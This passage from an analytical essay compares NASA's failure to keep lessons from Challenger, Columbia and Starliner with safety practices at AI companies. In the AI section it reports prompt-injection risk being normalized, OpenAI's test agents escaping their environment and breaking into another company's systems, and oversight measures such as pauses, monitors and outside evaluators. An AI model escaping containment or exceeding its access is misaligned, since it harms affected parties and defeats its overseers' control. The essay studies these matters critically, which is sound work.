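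Boin and van Eeten make a different criticism, that NASA had most of the listed traits and lost two crews anyway. They are unsure only whether it still had the flexibility in an emergency that it had shown in saving the crew of Apollo 13. They argue that NASA lacked any procedure for handling a respected engineer's doubt when no data supported it. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers presented charts that partly contradicted their own argument, and NASA's reviewers rejected it by their usual standards. NASA had those standards because it had found during Apollo that engineers would go on testing forever, since they could never prove an experimental spacecraft safe.

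This is persuasive about Challenger and less so about Columbia. In 2003 engineers asked for pictures that could have supplied the missing data, and managers turned them down. Good engineering practice would have been enough to justify the request, without any new procedure for intuitions. (Boin and van Eeten also describe the debris as ice that knocked off tiles. It was foam, and it made a hole in the wing's leading edge.)

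Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the theory has a more basic difficulty because it confuses reliability with safety. A part can do its own job on every flight and still endanger the vehicle. The tank's foam, for example, kept ice from forming, but pieces of it struck the orbiter.

The board could reply that a standard may be useful even if NASA could never fully meet it. The objection also weakens Mahler's argument only slightly. She discusses high-reliability theory but has her own definition of learning, and an agency can keep or lose a lesson even if it can't be highly reliable.

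### How much can two accidents show?

The publisher's page for Mahler's book predictably quotes favorable passages from journal reviews. The reviewer for the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* praised its "new and creative use of the well-studied NASA case." The reviewer for *Management Learning* thought its focus on underlying processes made the framework "transferable across various public sector settings or events."

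That last claim goes beyond the evidence. Mahler studied two accidents at one agency, which she chose because they had happened. Such a study can't show how often agencies cut budgets or rely on contractors without losing anyone. It also tends to miss what the reforms achieved. Vaughan points out that people looking back after Columbia easily overlook the mistakes that changes after Challenger prevented.

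The best reply is that Mahler studied 17 years of decisions with different outcomes. NASA kept the repaired booster joint, gave up central management of the shuttle and never granted the safety offices their independence. Comparing these decisions within one agency can show how a lesson was lost, but not how common such losses are, so it is about right to call her general conclusions hypotheses. Boin and van Eeten are equally careful, saying that no general rule can follow from their own two cases, NASA and California's electricity grid operator.

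Another weakness, harder to answer, is that these accounts are not independent of one another, though they largely agree about schedule pressure, culture and weak safety offices. The board used Vaughan's research on Challenger, and she worked on its staff and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the accidents. Mahler took her four causes from the official investigations. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler built their model on the same two disasters. The most independent evidence comes from material produced before Columbia was lost, such as the safety panel's 1995 warning and the 2001 survey of NASA's managers, and from the test on drug companies.

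### NASA after 2003

Vaughan saw NASA's first attempts to change its culture after Columbia and was not impressed. On December 16, 2003, the agency invited bids for a study of its culture, with proposals due on January 6, a deadline it later extended by ten days. It wanted data within six months and a transformed culture within 36. The winning contractor surveyed employees, 40 percent of whom responded, and then concentrated on training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up. This did nothing about budgets or schedules. After Vaughan gave a talk at Headquarters, two administrators asked her why NASA shouldn't simply replace people like the two engineers, one from each accident, who had pressed their concerns and then backed off when management opposed them.

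Other changes were better targeted. NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center to recheck recurring anomalies that engineers had already judged harmless, since the same kind of judgment had kept the foam from being scrutinized. NASA (2013) also acknowledged that before Columbia, its knowledge managers had favored technology for capturing what workers knew over helping workers share it with each other.

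In *Do Shocks Change Organizations?*, Donahue and O'Leary (2012) compared NASA's responses to its three fatal spacecraft disasters, including the Apollo fire of 1967, with the conditions that theorists consider necessary for organizational change. They drew on five years of participant observation as well as reports and news articles. They found that NASA had made many technical and procedural changes, but that barriers "embedded in the fabric of the agency" were likely to thwart change.

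We can't tell from the flight record whether they were right. The shuttle flew 22 more times between 2005 and its retirement in 2011 without a major incident, according to Sigma Pi Sigma's *Space is Hard*. Before that, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Even if the risk had stayed the same, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights without a loss. Chaikin, a space historian who helped create a NASA class on human behavior in spaceflight, heard a safety official tell engineers that the agency was setting a new record every day for time without a major accident in human spaceflight. That period includes the years from 2011 to 2020, when no astronauts reached orbit from American soil.

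NASA's safety specialists kept studying old accidents. Barth, Lilley and colleagues (2020), in *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations*, looked for patterns across earlier investigations and gave the results to current programs. This made the lessons available, but Mahler would count them as learned only if they changed how the programs worked.

NASA faced a test of this on June 5, 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts toward the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Several thrusters failed on the way, and the capsule lost some maneuverability before the mission regained control and docked. NASA studied the flight data, tested thrusters on the ground and decided to bring the capsule back empty. It landed that September, and the astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX vehicle.

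In findings NASA published in February 2026, its investigators blamed hardware failures and gaps in testing the capsule's fitness for flight, as well as "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns." Jared Isaacman, the NASA administrator, said the agency had let its goal of having two companies able to carry crews influence engineering and operational decisions. Aerospace America reported that this goal at times overrode technical concerns. According to Scientific American, Isaacman called poor decision-making and leadership the "most troubling failure."

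One finding about Starliner closely resembles the history of the O-rings and the foam. The spacecraft had flown two orbital tests without a crew, but according to a summary of the report quoted in Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner*, those flights returned too little data to diagnose the problems that appeared. Officials accepted the anomalies without finding the root cause, and then put people aboard.

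NASA also classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, about 20 months after launch. The category covers events that cost at least $2 million, destroy a crewed vehicle or involve certain losses of control, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. It also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The delay is troubling, but NASA eventually treated a near miss as seriously as a disaster, which it had failed to do with the foam loss of October 2002.

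The decision to return Starliner empty is the best evidence that NASA had learned something from Columbia. Managers were unsure how badly the orbiting spacecraft was damaged, so they gathered more data and did not risk the crew on an assumption that it would hold together. They also had another vehicle available, which made caution much easier than it would have been in 2003. The decisions before launch look worse, because officials again badly wanted to meet a program goal and launched a vehicle with faults they did not understand.

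NASA has since been losing staff again. In *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission*, Cartier (December 2026) reported that recent departures and the rapid consolidation of facilities had compromised the Goddard Space Flight Center's ability to carry out future missions safely and successfully. Goddard, in Maryland, works mainly on uncrewed science spacecraft, so the danger is mostly to the missions themselves. But NASA's leaders had already dealt with staff cuts once, halting them in 2000.

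## Does the case apply to companies that build advanced AI?

Several recent writers on AI have used the loss of Challenger as a warning, mostly drawing on Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. They say little about Columbia, so they explain how an organization comes to accept a danger, but not why it would do so again after investigators had told it what went wrong, which is the problem Mahler studied.

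### Challenger in writing about AI

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended an essay by Johann Rehberger about companies that let language models take consequential actions even though the text the models read may contain an attacker's instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax their human checks. According to Rehberger, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." The manager of the shuttle's tank reasoned similarly when he cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam.

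*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online essay from 2026, applies the idea to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had disclosed that it used Claude Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software for testing that same model, and that it was monitoring the risk. The essay compares this to the O-ring erosion that NASA documented and then accepted. The comparison seems premature, because NASA accepted erosion on flight after flight, while a single disclosure shows only that Anthropic knew about the problem. The comparison would be much stronger if Anthropic kept doing this and cited its earlier releases as evidence that the practice was safe.

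Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the argument at greater length. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and describe four mechanisms that preceded the disasters:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction, until the people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous. In AI the pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and between the United States and China.
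- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety. If a company releases a model without incident, it may conclude that both the model and its tests were sound.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Safety researchers, product teams and executives at an AI company work with different information and incentives.
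- Erosion of independent oversight occurs as regulators grow close to an industry. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the 737 MAX that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw. AI companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that a company could complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. They have better evidence for some of these mechanisms than for others. Anyone can read the companies' safety policies and see who enforces them. Barkett and colleagues also write that the burden of proof in AI has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA. But three of the four works they cite to support this were published in 2018 or earlier, so those three can't show what happens inside AI companies today.

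Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in disaster. The full evidence of drift appears only after the disaster. The important properties of an AI model are harder to measure than the erosion of an O-ring. People in AI safety are also more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. And the signs that worry Barkett and colleagues, such as resignations and rewritten policies, could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

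They do suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. If it is learning, we would expect it to revise its safety policies in response to new safety information and to strengthen or qualify its limits. If it is drifting, we would expect its revisions to follow its competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws six "unlearned lessons" from a wider set of disasters. Organizations misjudge risk, reward growth over caution, work in a permanent rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and push responsibility onto operators and users. One of the cases is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger its bonds. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.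 Kroll and colleagues think AI companies make a similar mistake when they treat a model's scores on standard tests as proof that a product is safe to use.

The word "unlearned" could be confusing because Kroll and colleagues use it for lessons that the AI industry has not learned from other industries, which Mahler would call "never learned."

Neither paper cites Mahler. Applying her questions to AI developers is therefore a new inference, and neither her study nor theirs has tested it.

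### Mahler's questions and the events of 2026

Mahler's account of learning suggests asking whether a company recognized a problem, whether it understood the cause, and whether its remedy lasted under pressure. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does well on recognition. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later published a report on the incident. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks.

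*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes OpenAI's slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. NASA, by contrast, kept flying after foam struck a booster in October 2002.

OpenAI did less well at addressing the cause. Its agents escaped again in September, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's improvements after July had not been enough. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The failed repair suggests that OpenAI had drawn what Mahler calls an incomplete lesson, though it doesn't prove that engineers misunderstood the fault.

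OpenAI then began to change its procedures. During the second pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

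By November OpenAI had more definite rules. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. Such rules come closer than a promise to what Mahler means by institutionalizing a lesson. But OpenAI published them only on November 18, so it is too early to tell whether they will last. NASA kept its double checks for about seven years after the shuttle returned to flight before deciding to drop them.

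The new safeguards are also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports a cost that managers will see every day, but they will rarely see the accidents that monitoring prevents. NASA's leaders faced the same imbalance when they cut inspections in the 1990s. OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading toward stock market listings, which will give investors more say over such costs.

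Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, criticized it for this in November. In August 2026, OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, and that it was as committed as before to scaling AI safely, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web reports that the company also pointed to a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

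Anthropic's February decision counts toward drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, because it made the company's rules more permissive. OpenAI's changes count toward learning, because the company tightened its rules after two incidents. But one change at each company is too little to establish a direction. The February decision also looks like unlearning in Mahler's sense, since it was deliberate and can be dated. However, Anthropic had made the commitment as a precaution, not after an accident of its own, so it is debatable whether the company discarded a lesson or only a plan.

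Anthropic's reason for not pausing depends on whether its safeguards work, and outsiders have had little way to check. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the access its own employees have. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some of the information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

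OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

A month before Anthropic published its terms, SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research center with some of those employees. The October terms partly answer the criticism, because METR can now publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but they don't address the point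 about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a government's legal powers.

NASA's experience suggests that the right to criticize is useful but not enough. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned of complacency in 1995, but NASA still handed operations to a single contractor. METR is more independent of the companies it examines than NASA's safety offices were of NASA, but it also lacks the power to stop work it considers unsafe.

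Safety staff who resign are another source of evidence. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the accounts of people who left the leading companies between 2024 and 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, with the dates of policy changes and competitors' releases. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed.

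Such complaints are hard to weigh because they are so general. Bryan O'Connor's resignation from NASA is more useful because he objected to one decision, and historians can check his warning against what followed. It would help if people leaving AI companies could be as specific, but confidentiality may prevent them.

### How far the comparison holds

NASA was a public agency flying one type of vehicle, and two fatal accidents 17 years apart allowed Mahler to compare what the agency knew before each. AI developers are private companies that compete with one another, replace their products within months and keep most of their records confidential. The events of 2026 described above were closer to the foam loss of October 2002, in that they were warnings a company could act on or explain away. None was an accident on the scale of Challenger.

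AI models change quickly, which makes it harder to tell when a company has lost a lesson. The shuttle that flew in 2003 was mostly the same vehicle as in 1988, so a check that made sense in 1988 generally still made sense in 2003. A safeguard designed for one AI model may be useless for the next. If a company drops it, researchers would need to know whether anyone had asked what danger it addressed and whether that danger remained.

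AI companies' finances also differ from NASA's. The shuttle program lost about a third of its purchasing power in the 1990s, while the leading AI developers have been growing fast. They are less likely than NASA to cut safety staff for lack of money, and more likely to give them too little time. Kroll and colleagues would call this a permanent rush. NASA's rush to launch Node 2 on time is therefore a better parallel than its budget cuts.

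In Mahler's case, NASA faced no close equivalent to the competition among AI companies. When it grounded the shuttle for 32 months, there was no other American crewed spacecraft to take its customers. An AI company that stopped for that long would probably fall far behind, so even managers who remember a lesson have a strong reason not to act on it. But AI companies can also learn from their rivals' failures, which NASA had less chance to do.

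A more basic objection is that safety practices from mature industries won't work in AI at all. A reader of *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an online post that looked for lessons in nuclear plants and air traffic control, argued that checklists work in aviation because people understand aircraft well, but that AI research lacks this understanding. If companies import expensive procedures that don't fit, staff will go through the motions and then start skipping steps, and the procedures themselves will lead to normalization of deviance.

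Joshua Achiam of OpenAI took the opposite view in 2021, writing that the usual safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough. The post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) is partly a reply to him. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Engineers in other fields start with a detailed specification of what a product must do, and the post jokes that almost nobody working on AGI alignment has asked for one.

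Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is less exceptional than people in the field suppose. Large internet services are also complex and constantly changing, yet companies keep them running through a discipline called site reliability engineering, in which executives agree in advance on an "error budget," the amount of failure a service may have. Once a team has used up the budget, the company can delay launching new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

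An AI developer could adopt the same arrangement without a complete specification of its models, by deciding before a training run which findings would stop it. But Kroll and colleagues think error budgets work mainly because reliability engineers campaigned for them and got executives to commit in advance to putting a long-term reputation for reliability ahead of short-term pressure to ship products. Where safety also conflicts with a company's long-term interests, they argue that the commitment has to come from outside forces such as regulation. They also share the worry about empty procedures, arguing that an official critic who lacks independence, information or influence can make a project look well scrutinized without making it any safer.

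The objection is weaker against Mahler's case than against comparisons with airlines, because the shuttle was also experimental. Her questions require a company only to keep track of what it has already found out about its technology, not to understand it fully.

### What outside records could add

Much of the public record that Mahler relied on at NASA has no equivalent for AI developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, not just their models, with access to governance records and staff interviews. The auditors would periodically assess things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and do extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases.

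They grade audits on four levels. The lowest matches the best current practice. They recommend the second, which relies less on companies' own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that auditing could decline into "a checkbox exercise," and suggest a separate body to audit the auditors.

The law already requires some records. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue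 delay.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases," to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they will get around human oversight. Internal use matters here because the agents in the July incident were still being tested.

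Both laws define most reportable incidents by the harm they cause, such as death, injury or serious damage. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A duty to report only harmful incidents would not have covered the foam loss of October 2002, which hurt nobody but was the best warning NASA had. By contrast, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by an engineer from the refining and chemicals industry, counts investigating near misses among the trade's basic tools.

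Barkett and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI modeled on the one in aviation, where people can report hazards anonymously and without blame. This would probably bring in more reports of near misses. NASA's managers told GAO in 2001 that admitting a mistake could damage a career, and staff at AI companies may well feel the same. But anonymous reports would be of limited use for Mahler's purpose of telling unlearning from forgetting, which requires knowing who made a decision, when, and what that person had been told.

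California's law has the same limitation. It exempts incident reports from public records requests and, starting in 2027, requires the state to publish only an anonymized annual summary. Barkett and colleagues also propose that companies document each safety objection and answer it in writing, which would help more. If a company had to keep those answers and eventually let outsiders read them, researchers could later find out whether its managers had forgotten a danger or had decided to accept it.
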